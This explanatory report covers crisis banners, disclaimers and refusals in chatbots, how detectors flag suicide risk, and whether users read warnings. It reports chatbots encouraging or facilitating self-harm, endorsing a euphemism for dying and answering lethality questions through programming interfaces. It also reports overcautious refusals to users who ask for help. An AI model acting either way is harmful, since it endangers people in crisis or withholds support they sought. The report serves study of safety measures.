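# Warnings and crisis messages in chatbots for users at risk of self-harm, and whether users notice and act on them

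## What warnings do chatbots show, and what is each meant to do?

General-purpose chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini answer questions on almost any subject. Companion chatbots, such as the characters on Character.AI, act as a friend, a partner or a fictional character. People bring their troubles to both kinds, and some are thinking about suicide or hurting themselves. The companies respond with on-screen notices about the software's limits, reminders that no human is replying, suggestions to take a break, and contact details for crisis lines. These lines, such as the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline in the United States, connect people in crisis with a person by phone, text or chat.

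It helps to consider these messages separately, because a line of small print under the chat window has little in common with a button that dials 988.

### Who the messages are for

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that, in any one week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT's active users have a conversation that points explicitly to a possible plan or intention to die by suicide. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, according to *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), a study of people who turned to chatbots during a mental health crisis. The Australian Psychological Society multiplied these figures to get 1.2 million people a week.

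OpenAI warns that the estimate may change materially as its methods mature. These conversations are so rare that any detector (the part of a system that judges whether a message signals risk) will raise some false alarms if it is to catch a useful share of the real cases, so the 1.2 million may include people who were not planning suicide. But the 0.15% also leaves out, by its wording, users who say only that they wish they were dead. OpenAI's second figure, 0.05% of messages, includes suicidal thoughts and implicit signs, but it counts messages rather than people. Neither figure measures the share of users who have suicidal thoughts of any kind. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (May 2026) described serious cases as rare and gave no newer percentage.

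Clinicians grade suicidal ideation, or thoughts of suicide, by severity. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, defines passive ideation as a wish to be dead without an intention to act, and active ideation as thinking about ending one's life. It lists planning, intent, preparation and an attempt as the stages beyond active ideation. Many clinicians use the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale to place a person on this range, so different services can describe severity in the same terms.

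People move between these grades in both directions, sometimes within one conversation, so a correct reading of one message may be out of date a few messages later. A grade also does not predict whether someone will die by suicide. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention center, who estimated that of every hundred people at high risk, only three or four die by suicide over the next couple of years. Those deaths have no single cause. Earlier attempts, psychiatric conditions, trauma, isolation and recent stressful events all raise the risk, while treatment, reasons for living and close ties to other people lower it.

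Clinicians use the term non-suicidal self-injury for cases where people hurt themselves without wishing to die, often to relieve acute emotional pain. Self-injury and suicidal thoughts often occur in the same person over time, and past self-injury is among the more reliable signs of later suicide risk. For self-injury, therapists teach other ways of getting through the pain. For suicidal thoughts, they may put more weight on a safety plan, which is a written list of the person's own warning signs, coping steps and people to contact. Chatbot safeguards tend to group the two together, so someone who self-injures without wishing to die may well be shown the number of a suicide line.

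### The kinds of message

Six kinds cover nearly everything that the large chatbots display.

| Message | Where it appears | What sets it off | What the user should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing disclaimer | A fixed line in the chat window | Nothing; every user sees it | Rely less on the answers and check them |
| Non-human reminder | At the start of a chat, or at intervals during it | The start of a session, or the clock | Remember that no person is replying |
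| Break reminder | In or over the chat | A long session | Stop for a while |
| Crisis referral in a reply | In the chatbot's own text | The model's reading of the conversation | Contact a crisis line, a clinician or a trusted person |
| Crisis banner | In a panel separate from the reply | A detector, often a separate program | Press a button to call, text or chat |
| Refusal | In place of the answer | A request for harmful content, or any mention of the subject | Drop the request, and take up a referral if there is one |

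Character.AI's standing disclaimer combines two of these in one line. The wording, stored in July 2026 by ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, describes the chatbot as not a real person and adds "Treat everything it says as fiction." That instruction is sensible for someone enjoying a story but blunt for someone in distress because, taken literally, it also covers a character's suggestion to call a crisis line.

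The non-human reminder has a narrower purpose, which is to tell users that they are not talking to a person. The California Legislature's *CA SB243* requires operators of companion chatbots to give this reminder to users they know are minors. Break reminders depend on how long someone has been chatting. OpenAI added what it describes as gentle reminders during long sessions, and Character.AI announced a notice after an hour of use. These reminders can reach a person whose messages show no sign of risk, but they also reach everyone else, so their wording can't be specific to people at risk.

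Character.AI has since barred users under 18 from open-ended chats with its characters, starting on 25 November 2025, according to Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner. They can still make videos and stories with the characters.

### Medical disclaimers and their decline

Besides the standing disclaimer, a model may write a similar one into its answer, stating that it is an AI, that it is not a doctor, and that its reply is no substitute for medical advice. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) found such disclaimers in 26.3% of answers from 2022 models and 0.97% of answers from 2025 models.

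The researchers collected 500 health questions like those people type into search engines, 100 each on symptoms and treatment, emergencies, medication safety, mental health, and test results. Between late February and mid-April 2025, they tested models from OpenAI, xAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek, asking each model every question three times. They then searched the answers, by pattern-matching and by hand, for explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional. They did not count advice to consult a doctor, reasoning that it doesn't tell users about the model's own limits.

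The team tested all the models within the same few weeks, so the years are the models' release years. The average share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for 2022 to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. The 2022 figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The fall was steeper on mental health questions, where GPT-3.5 Turbo attached a disclaimer to 80.7% of answers and GPT-4 to 43.7%. Of the four 2025 models, only Gemini 2.0 Flash attached any disclaimers to mental health answers, and its rate across all topics was 2.1%.

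Sharma and colleagues also tested models on mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin, and report a similar drop in disclaimers, from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash attached disclaimers for 26% to 69% of images, depending on the type, and a simple average of the four 2025 models would be about 10%. The overall figures for text questions do match the rates for individual models.

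It is less clear why the disclaimers disappeared, because the companies do not publish the training choices behind them. In *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher who took no part in the study, suggested a commercial motive to O'Donnell. He said that without disclaimers, people worry less about false advice and use the product more. Accuracy may also play a part, since the models that diagnosed the medical images better included fewer disclaimers.

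The rule about doctors greatly affects how to read the headline result. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) counted disclaimers and referrals on one five-step scale, from no warning to urgent advice to see a professional. They sent 227 real patient queries to four models in July 2025. Of the 908 answers, 97% advised seeing a medical professional, and the advice was more pressing in more urgent cases. A model did most of the grading, with moderate to substantial agreement with two doctors, and only 15 of the queries were psychiatric. Still, three models appear in both studies, and the difference in results is clearest for Grok 3, which wrote no disclaimers in Sharma and colleagues' study but gave an explicit or urgent referral in 89% of its answers in Reis and colleagues' study.

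Measured disclaimer rates also depend on the prompt and on how a disclaimer is defined. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a 2026 study of hip X-rays in children with cerebral palsy, found disclaimers in 60% of Claude's answers and 96.9% of GPT-4o's. Its example of a disclaimer included the instruction that the child's medical team must review the image.

The models have largely dropped the sentence about being a machine but still advise users to see someone. That advice is more useful to a person at risk because it gives them something to do. These findings don't bear directly on crisis messages, because Sharma and colleagues used search-style questions rather than disclosures of suicidal intent. They also reached the models through programming interfaces, where neither a fixed notice in the chat window nor a crisis banner would have appeared.

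### Crisis referrals, banners and refusals

A crisis referral is any message that points a user at risk to help outside the chat. A December 2025 post by Anthropic describes two ways of showing one. Claude can write the referral into its own reply. Training rewards the model for suitable answers, and standing instructions that it receives before each conversation add guidance on sensitive subjects. The website can also display a banner, which is triggered by a classifier, a small AI model that only scans conversations for signs of risk. The two methods work separately, so either referral can appear without the other. For example, a banner may appear above a reply that continues the user's short story.

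Anthropic's published protocol for its banner covers people who may be expressing thoughts of suicide or self-harm, people asking how to help someone else, and fiction with significant themes of suicide or self-harm. According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, the company would rather offer support that a user does not need than miss someone who could use it. Users can dismiss the banner, which hides it for about two hours. It leads to crisis lines chosen by location and to a safety plan, hosted by the nonprofit Koko, that takes about five minutes to fill in. When Common Sense Media (2026), a child-safety nonprofit, tested Claude with accounts representing teenagers, the option to call or text 988 appeared in the chat once testers signaled a crisis.

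ChatGPT shows a small message with a heading such as "Help is available" or "Just checking in". OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT* lists two triggers: what the user types, and the pages they visit in Atlas, the company's web browser. The second is unusual because a person can set it off without writing anything to the chatbot. OpenAI and Anthropic both get their lists of crisis lines from ThroughLine, so their products differ more in how they present the lines than in which ones they offer.

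*An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026) describes two panels that Google's Gemini shows for different levels of concern. A "Help is available" panel appears when a conversation suggests that the user may need mental health information. When there are signs of a potential crisis over suicide or self-harm, Gemini shows a different panel that lets the user call, text or chat with a crisis line, or open its website, with one touch. That option then stays visible for the rest of the conversation, which is nearly the opposite of Anthropic's two-hour gap. A permanent button is still there if a hesitant user changes their mind, but users are more likely to stop noticing it than a banner that goes away. The companies' announcements include no data on which works better.

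Character.AI's pop-up was cruder at first. The company's 2024 safety update, quoted by Futurism, described a resource that appears when a user enters certain phrases about self-harm or suicide and directs them to the national lifeline. By December of that year, the company told Axios for *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024), the pop-up appeared only "in certain cases" of language "referencing suicide or self-harm". Futurism also found characters on the platform that claimed expertise in crisis intervention, so a user could see a pop-up recommending trained humans while talking to a fictional counselor that offered the same help.

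Refusals belong with these messages because they often come with a referral. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to decline requests for instructions for suicide or self-harm and to show local crisis resources instead. According to CHAI's *Urgent Help and Support Services*, the companion app scans every user message, and when it finds self-harm content it either generates no reply or substitutes a safer one; a user who expresses intent also gets a notice about crisis services. Chatbots vary widely in how much they offer beyond the refusal. Saltz and Leibowicz collected replies from several products in early 2026. In one, the chatbot acknowledged the user's pain, listed four ways to reach a crisis service and suggested kinds of people to talk to. Another contained only an apology, a refusal and a web address.

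They also compared the companies' published policies as of February 2026. Meta supplied a classifier to outside developers who build on its models and let them decide whether to block replies or show banners. DeepSeek had no public policy on the subject. They found no company that connected users at risk directly to a person.

OpenAI's Trusted Contact, which arrived three months later, comes closer to that. An adult user names another adult, who must accept the role within a week. If the automated system detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may alert this contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained reviewers then assess the case, with a target of under an hour, and decide whether to send the contact a short notice that contains no transcript. Unlike the other messages in the table, which leave the next step to the user, this one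 can bring in another person even if the user does not respond, but only if the user set it up beforehand.

### From detection to action

A crisis banner helps in the way its designers intend only if a series of things happens in order. The system detects the risk. It shows a message. The user notices the message, reads it, believes that it applies to them, and acts on it. Each step works only on the people who got through the one before, so the shares multiply:

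*share who act = detected × shown × noticed × read × believed × acted*

As an illustration, if 1,000 users are at risk and each step from detection to action succeeds 80% of the time, the system detects 800 of them and shows a message to 640. Of these, 512 notice it, 410 read it, 328 think it is meant for them, and 262 act on it. Even a perfect detector would raise the final number only to 328, because the other five steps would still lose people.

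The kinds of message enter this chain at different points. Standing disclaimers, reminders that the chatbot is not human, and timed break reminders need no detection, so they avoid the first loss. They can lose users later because everyone sees them, which gives no one much reason to feel personally addressed. Crisis banners can be too specific. Someone who self-injures without wanting to die may notice and read the banner, but stop at the fifth step because it talks about suicide.

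The last step, what users do after seeing a message, is the hardest to observe. A company can count presses on a call button, but it cannot see whether a user phones a sister the next morning, or calls nobody but gets through the night. OpenAI and Anthropic publish percentages for how their models handle suicide and self-harm, but these measure how well the replies match each company's own view of a good answer, not what users did next.

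In the Goldberg-Huxley pathway to care, an older psychiatric model that Saltz and Leibowicz summarize, people pass from distress to treatment through a series of filters (recognition, disclosure, referral and access). Stigma, cost, waiting lists and distrust of institutions hold some people back at each filter. Disclosure also comes before referral in a chatbot conversation. Many people avoid mentioning suicidal thoughts because they fear involuntary hospitalization, and if they are as guarded with a chatbot as with a doctor, the chatbot's detector has no mention of those thoughts to pick up.

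## How does a chatbot recognise that a user may be at risk?

In a typed conversation, a detector can use only the user's words, without their tone of voice, facial expression or medical record. In both ChatGPT and Claude, the chatbot model and a separate classifier assess those words for signs of risk.

### From a message to a decision

The model's own judgment of risk leaves no separate record. Training has made certain replies more likely after a message about wanting to die, such as a question about safety or a crisis line number, and these replies are the only visible sign that the model has recognised the risk. If the reply doesn't address the risk, an outside observer can't tell whether the model failed to recognise it or recognised it and responded badly.

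A classifier takes a stretch of conversation and returns a score, and the system acts if the score passes a threshold the company has chosen. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) built a research tool that works this way and published its settings in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. They gave a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, one message at a time along with the three before it. The model scored, from 0 to 10, how well the message fitted a description, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts.

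The researchers counted a score of seven or more as a match for most descriptions, but required nine for those about harm. At that threshold, the tool marked 81 messages as suicidal, and two researchers who read all of them agreed with 69. It marked 133 messages as violent, and they agreed with only 82, so one threshold can give quite different error rates for different subjects. The stricter threshold may also have excluded real cases that scored seven or eight.

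Companies face the same choice with live users. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT had sometimes failed to block content it should have, usually because the classifier rated the content as less serious than it was. OpenAI said it was adjusting the thresholds.

A product can have several thresholds because a flag can trigger different responses. It can bring up a banner, make the system refuse a request, or change which model replies. In October 2025, OpenAI described a router that sends the parts of a conversation showing acute distress to a different model from the one the user had selected. In ChatGPT, the most serious flags can trigger an alert to the user's Trusted Contact or, according to OpenAI, to a parent whose account is linked to a teenager's.

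A low threshold makes sense for a banner, which the user can ignore, and a much higher one for an alert to a relative about something the user typed in private.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate detector can be wrong most of the time when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose that a chatbot has one million users and 1,500 of them are at risk, which matches OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% a week. Suppose also that the detector catches 90% of the users at risk and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It finds 1,350 people and misses 150. But 1% of the other 998,500 users is 9,985 false alarms, so only about 12% of the flags are right:

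*share of flags that are right = users correctly flagged ÷ (users correctly flagged + users wrongly flagged)*

The false-alarm rate matters far more for a chatbot than in a psychiatric clinic, where a large share of patients might be at risk. The table shows what happens when the false-alarm rate falls. All the accuracy figures are assumptions used only to show the arithmetic.

| Assumed detector | At-risk users found | At-risk users missed | False alarms | Flags that are right |
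|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 1,350 | 150 | 9,985 | 12% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 1,350 | 150 | 999 | 57% |
| Catches 60%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 900 | 600 | 999 | 47% |

Reaching 57% requires a better detector. If a company only raises the threshold on its existing detector, its results will be closer to the bottom row, because a higher threshold excludes weak but genuine signals along with the noise. In this example, about 9,000 fewer people would receive a false alarm, but the detector would miss another 450 who were at risk.

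Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how each error affects the user. If the detector misses someone at risk, the chatbot replies as usual. At best, the person isn't shown a crisis line. At worst, the chatbot gives them information they could use to hurt themselves, because it would have withheld that information only if it had recognised the risk.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what it triggers. Users can dismiss an unneeded banner in a moment, although some find it hurtful. A refusal is worse for a bereaved parent trying to understand a death, or for someone who wants to talk about suicidal thoughts they had years ago. Alerting a friend unnecessarily reveals something private and can't be undone.

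The example counts users, but a classifier scores messages or stretches of conversation, so the chance of an error grows as a user sends more messages. If a detector wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000 and a user sends 50 messages in a week, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%. This assumes that the errors are independent. In practice they cluster, so a few users, such as a crime novelist, may see the banner repeatedly while most never see it.

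Rarity also makes a detector hard to test. A random sample of 10,000 users would include about 15 at risk, too few to measure reliably how many the detector catches. OpenAI says this is why it also runs tests before release on especially difficult conversations, chosen because they are likely to draw a bad response. In the addendum to GPT-5's safety report, OpenAI cautions that error rates on such tests do not represent average traffic. A company's test score therefore can't simply be put into the formula above.

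### Hints spread over many turns

A detector can judge a plain statement of wanting to die without seeing any other messages. Other signs of risk may appear only across several messages. For example, a user might mention on Monday that they have lost their job, ask on Wednesday how to find a new home for a dog, and thank the chatbot for everything on Friday. Each message has an ordinary explanation. Together they might worry a friend, but they could also come from someone who is moving abroad for work.

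A classifier that scores one message at a time would give three low scores. Giving it the whole conversation helps, but only if that conversation contains all three messages. Longer text also contains more chance combinations that look like a warning sign, so catching more real patterns can bring more false alarms.

*AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) reviews how general-purpose and companion chatbots detect and respond to suicide risk. The reviewers work at Crisis Text Line, a text-message crisis service. The studies they reviewed almost entirely tested the easier case, in which a chatbot responds to a single message written by researchers, usually with adults in mind. Chatbots did best when the risk was obviously low or obviously high, and had more trouble with intermediate or ambiguous cases. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide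 risk assessment?*, a 2026 review of 11 studies, reports the same weakness in general-purpose chatbots.

Several studies in the Crisis Text Line review found that chatbots have trouble with indirect language. In one, messages paired a painful event with a practical question that could bear on suicide, and chatbots responded inappropriately at least 20% of the time. In another, researchers posing as a teenage girl used a euphemism for dying, and 30% of the chatbots supported the idea. In tests that imitated teenagers, chatbots also missed warning signs spread over several messages, although newer versions had become much better with explicit statements. One study found that some chatbots offered crisis resources in lower-risk cases but missed more obvious high-risk ones.

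Zuromski and colleagues consider these failures especially serious for young people because they often disclose risk gradually and indirectly. But none of the youth studies they reviewed used real conversations between young people and chatbots. Researchers instead imagined how a teenager would hint at suicide, and their hints may be easier or harder to catch than real ones.

Longer conversations do not always make recognition worse. In July 2025, Judd, Vaz and colleagues asked 43 US clinicians and trainees to play fictional clients talking to OLMo-2-32b, an open model that the Allen Institute for AI released in April 2025 (*Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, 2025). Each client revealed seven risk factors in turn, such as hopelessness, a past suicide attempt or past self-injury, which the clinicians put into their own words. The clinicians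 marked 829 replies for five features, including whether the reply named the danger and whether it invited the client to go on talking.

The odds that the model would name the danger rose by 62% about every two turns. Each message in this experiment contained a recognized risk factor, so the task was different from detecting risk across three messages that each look harmless. That difference explains why the result seems to contradict reports that chatbots miss risk when users disclose it gradually.

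The model also became less likely to invite the client to continue as the client disclosed more. After a mention of past self-injury, the chance of such an invitation was about 5% on the first turn and 0.8% on the seventh.

In the same experiment, how often the model seemed to recognise risk depended heavily on how recognition was defined. The model's first reply named the danger for 85% of messages about past self-injury but only 27% of those about past suicidal thoughts. Yet the odds of the model suggesting a specific source of help were 27 times as high for past suicidal thoughts as for hopelessness, so something in those messages had clearly affected the reply. The clinicians' rule did not count a helpline on its own as naming the danger, so the 27% probably understates how often the model detected the risk. It does show how often a client would have felt that the reply addressed what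 they had said.

A chatbot needs some form of memory to connect warning signs from separate conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that a model writes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. In internal tests on simulated high-risk conversations, a wider set of updates improved safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases by 50% within long conversations. Across separate conversations, the gain for GPT-5.5 Instant was 39%.

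The announcement gives no starting rates, so a 50% improvement could be a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a mistaken note can cause a false alarm in a later conversation, and the user will have no idea why.

### How VERA-MH scores recognition

VERA-MH is an open-source evaluation that the mental health company Spring Health developed to test how safely chatbots respond to suicidal thoughts. One language model plays the user, the chatbot under test replies, and another language model judges the finished conversation. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with 100 fictional users, of whom 30 are at high risk, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk and 10 at no risk. The recommended test runs two conversations of up to 30 turns with each user.

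The judge answers up to 35 questions, most of them yes-or-no, grouped under five headings. Two headings concern recognition. "Detects potential risk" covers whether the chatbot picked up statements that might signal danger, and "Confirms risk" covers whether it then asked about them. The questions run from the most harmful failure to the least. Within each heading, the first "yes" determines the rating, and the judge gives "best practice" only after finding none of the listed faults.

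The scoring treats missing a sign of risk, which it labels "high potential for harm", as worse than seeing risk where there is none, which it labels "suboptimal". It is also a weak test of false alarms, because only 20 of the 200 conversations involve a user with no risk. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of such conversations would have about an 82% chance of making no mistakes on those 20, yet the earlier example shows how much damage a 1% rate does among a million users.

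*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, June 2026) checked an earlier version against human judgment, using 90 simulated conversations, 30 each with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro. Three clinicians from a group of six rated each conversation, giving 270 ratings under each heading. The clinicians faulted the chatbot for failing to flag a risk in only four ratings (1.5%), but in 144 (53.3%) they faulted it for failing to establish whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe.

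This large gap matters because asking a question is the easiest way to deal with an uncertain signal. A detector that is right 12% of the time is too unreliable to justify alerting a relative, but it may be good enough to justify asking the user directly if they are thinking about suicide. Their answer gives the system better evidence. Judd and colleagues cite clinical research showing that asking about suicide does not put the idea into a person's head.

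The 1.5% figure probably makes the chatbots look better at recognising risk than they are, because simulated users do not always hide what they are instructed to hide. Clinicians' ratings of how openly each simulated user disclosed risk matched the intended level only 36.5% of the time. Belli and colleagues also warn against using the detection score by itself as a measure of accuracy.

The clinicians agreed fairly well, scoring 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. The automated judge agreed with their consensus at 0.81. However, the four models tested as judges caught only 77% to 85% of the clinicians' "high potential for harm" ratings, so each missed at least 15%.

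Belli and colleagues later ran the 100-user version of VERA-MH on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Grok 4, in a paper dated May 2026. VERA-MH reaches all these models through programming interfaces and scores only the text of the reply. The scores therefore measure the model's judgment and aren't affected by the separate classifier or a crisis banner.

### Companion and general-purpose chatbots

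*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbot products through their public interfaces. The researchers, most of them at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, ran 960 simulated conversations of 20 turns each on the versions available between May and July 2026, and published the results that October. A language model played six characters, from a teenager to an elderly widow, at two stages: suicidal thoughts without a plan, and explicit planning. Each product had 60 conversations at each stage.

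Another model, GPT-5.4, marked every reply as recognizing the risk, partly recognizing it or missing it. To count as "recognized", a reply had to match the seriousness of what the user had disclosed. A conversation counted as fully recognized if at least 60% of the replies to risky messages met that standard. But if the chatbot missed even one message about planning or acting, the conversation could count as partly recognized at most.

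| Chatbot | Fully recognized, suicidal thoughts | Fully recognized, planning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 96.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 76.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 70.0% |
| Character.AI, three characters | 61.7% to 88.3% | 16.7% to 28.3% |

It seems strange that recognition fell when the danger became more explicit. The scoring may explain part of the drop, since the rule about missed planning messages applies much more often in the planning conversations. But the same rule applied to every product, and GPT-5.5's recognition did not drop. For the Character.AI characters, partial recognition rose as full recognition fell, so many of their replies acknowledged some distress but treated it as less serious than it was.

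Over both stages, Replika and the Character.AI characters fully recognized the risk in 44% to 58% of conversations. The companion apps also gave far fewer crisis referrals than the general-purpose chatbots, with a coverage of 5.4% against 82.9%. Zuromski and colleagues found a similar pattern in earlier studies and suggest that products built to keep people engaged may be poorly suited to setting limits.

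Recognising that a user is at risk does not by itself stop a chatbot from responding harmfully. Grok 4.3 fully recognised the risk in 85% of its conversations, but 82.5% of all its conversations contained at least five instances of harmful behaviour, such as validating harmful beliefs or taking the place of professional care.

The differences between products are large enough to take seriously, but the exact percentages are less reliable. Six experts reviewed the definitions in the scoring guide, but the team does not report comparing GPT-5.4's labels with clinicians' own readings of the conversations. The characters also spoke in ways typical of Singapore, including Singlish, which may have affected some models more than others.

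### The same models in apps and through programming interfaces

Developers can build their own products on a company's model through a programming interface. In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how much protection is lost when a model is reached this way instead of through its public website. On 9–11 March 2026, they sent 30 questions about suicide to GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Grok-4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Scout. They asked each question 100 times through the website and 100 times through the programming interface with no added instructions, collecting 30,000 replies.

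Thirteen clinicians had graded the questions by how risky it would be to answer them. A classifier then marked whether each reply gave the specific information requested. For very-high-risk questions, the models gave that information in 24.8% of replies through the programming interface and 4.6% on the websites. For high-risk questions, the figures were 80.1% and 48.4%. The models answered almost all the low-risk questions directly in both settings.

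The gap between the programming interface and the website suggests that much of the caution in a consumer product comes from what the company adds around the model, such as standing instructions and filters. The clearest example is Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answered one very-high-risk question about lethality every time through the programming interface and never on the website. Gemini was the exception, with slightly more direct answers on its website (76.7%) than through its programming interface (71.0%). A game or study app built on the same model as a consumer product lacks these instructions and filters unless its developer adds them.

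More caution did not always help the user. In one question, the user said they were having suicidal thoughts and asked for advice. Grok answered directly in all 100 attempts through the programming interface but in none on its website. The other four chatbots gave direct advice on their websites in 90 to 100 of the attempts. Some of the replies that did not count as direct still pointed to a source of help, but a refusal is a poor response to someone who has followed the advice of prevention campaigns and asked for help.

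Cantor and colleagues measured answers, which are only indirect evidence of when a model recognizes risk. A model may recognize danger but still give the information and add a crisis line. Of the direct answers to high-risk and very-high-risk questions, 67.5% included a referral. Each question was a single message, and most mentioned suicide outright, so the results don't show how the websites handle hints.

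### What real conversations add

Between September 2025 and January 2026, Moore and colleagues collected 391,562 chat messages donated by 19 users who reported psychological harm from chatbots, or by their families. About 81% of the conversations were with GPT-4o and 12% with GPT-5. Using their tool at its strict setting, the researchers found 69 messages that they confirmed as expressing suicidal or self-harm thoughts.

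After those 69 messages, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or referred the user to outside help in 56.4% of cases. It acknowledged the user's painful feelings in 66.2% and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. These results, from unscripted conversations, are worse than most of the simulated tests would predict for an explicit disclosure.

These figures do not give a rate for chatbots in general, because the researchers looked for people whose conversations had gone wrong and left out logs that showed no sign of delusions. Some logs were very long, so a few heavy users can supply many of the messages. The models are also old. The 56.4% is based on the chatbot's messages and does not include any banners that may have appeared beside them.

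No outsider has measured how often the detectors in today's products catch a person at risk. Zuromski and colleagues found virtually no research on real-time detection in deployed consumer chatbots. False alarms are easier to study than misses, because a company can have clinicians read a sample of the conversations that its system flagged. To count the misses, they would have to read the conversations that it did not flag. In the worked example, the 150 missed users are among about 989,000 people with no flag, so clinicians would have to read the conversations of about 66,000 users to find ten of them.

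## Do users notice and read warnings, and does placement matter?

A user may not see a crisis banner or disclaimer, may see it without reading it, or may read it and carry on as before. Researchers have studied these failures with online contracts, browser security warnings and, more recently, chatbots. They mostly observed students, paid online participants and people browsing the web, so their results may not apply to people in crisis.

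### Four measures of attention

A study of whether a warning works may measure any of four outcomes, and success on one does not guarantee success on the next.

| Measure | How researchers get it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The warning was on screen | Software logs each display | Whether anyone looked |
| The eye fell on it | An eye tracker records where the gaze rests and for how long | Whether the person took in the words |
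| The user can recall it | Researchers ask afterwards whether the person saw it and what it said | Whether it affected any decision |
| The user changed course | Click logs, or a comparison of choices made with and without the warning | Whether the person read the warning or understood it |

An eye tracker estimates many times a second where on the screen a person is looking. It separates fixations, when the gaze rests on one spot, from saccades, the quick jumps between spots. Long fixations suggest the text is hard to process, and many saccades suggest searching or rereading.

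In *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) asked 40 people on a research campus to read news articles, some of which had a notice at the top about the use of AI. The researchers told everyone to read the notice first, but six people said in interviews they had missed or skipped it in at least one session.

The team excluded those six people from its analysis, which makes sense for a study of how a notice affects its readers. But a company needs to know the results for everyone shown the notice, including those who overlook it.

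Eye tracking showed longer fixations and more saccades when people read articles with a one-line notice than when they read articles with a detailed notice or none. Prajod and colleagues suggest that a one-line notice leaves readers with an unanswered question, so they look harder for the answer. But their measurements cover the notice and the article together, so they don't show how long anyone looked at the notice itself.

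Attention to a label does not necessarily make people more cautious. In *See, trust, and interact*, Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 60 high school students in Henan, China, as they looked at social media posts with replies from AI bots. A simple label beside the bot's username increased both the students' attention to the bots and their trust in them. The study was small, with the 60 students split into three groups, but it is a reason not to treat increased attention alone as success.

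### Accepting terms without reading them

Most people who confirm that they have read the terms of service have not read them. For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2016), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 people to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. About 74% skipped the privacy policy by choosing a "quick join" option. Those who opened it spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that should have taken 30 minutes. At a normal reading speed, that is enough time for about 320 words, or 4% of the policy. Readers of the terms of service spent an average of 51 seconds on a text that should have taken 16 minutes.

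Jeff Sovern writes in a blog post that the participants were undergraduates in a communications class, and he quotes a clause in the terms that assigned users' first-born children to the network. York University's *service agreement sees internet users consenting to give up a kidney* (2022) reports that 77.6% of participants in a follow-up agreed to the privacy policy without opening it, and 83.4% accepted terms that demanded a kidney or a limb in exchange for the service. Obar largely blames the design, which lets people agree with one click without opening the text.

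The findings about reading time don't apply to a crisis banner, which is only a sentence or two long, but users probably still have the habit of pressing whatever button lets them continue. If a chatbot made every user press "OK" on a crisis message before continuing, the company's records would show that nearly everyone who continued had acknowledged it, but the company couldn't tell from those records how many had read it.

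### Browser warnings

Web browsers show a full-page warning when a site may contain malware, may be trying to steal passwords (phishing), or has a connection that the browser can't confirm as secure (an SSL warning). The user can turn back or click through to the site. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reported on more than 25 million of these warnings, which Firefox and Chrome logged during everyday browsing.

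Firefox users clicked through a tenth of malware and phishing warnings, and Chrome users a quarter. For SSL warnings, the rates were 33% in Firefox and 70% in Chrome, according to Dark Reading's *Chrome Users More Likely To Ignore Security Warnings*. Akhawe and Felt concluded that security warnings can be effective in practice, contrary to a common view that people ignore nearly all of them.

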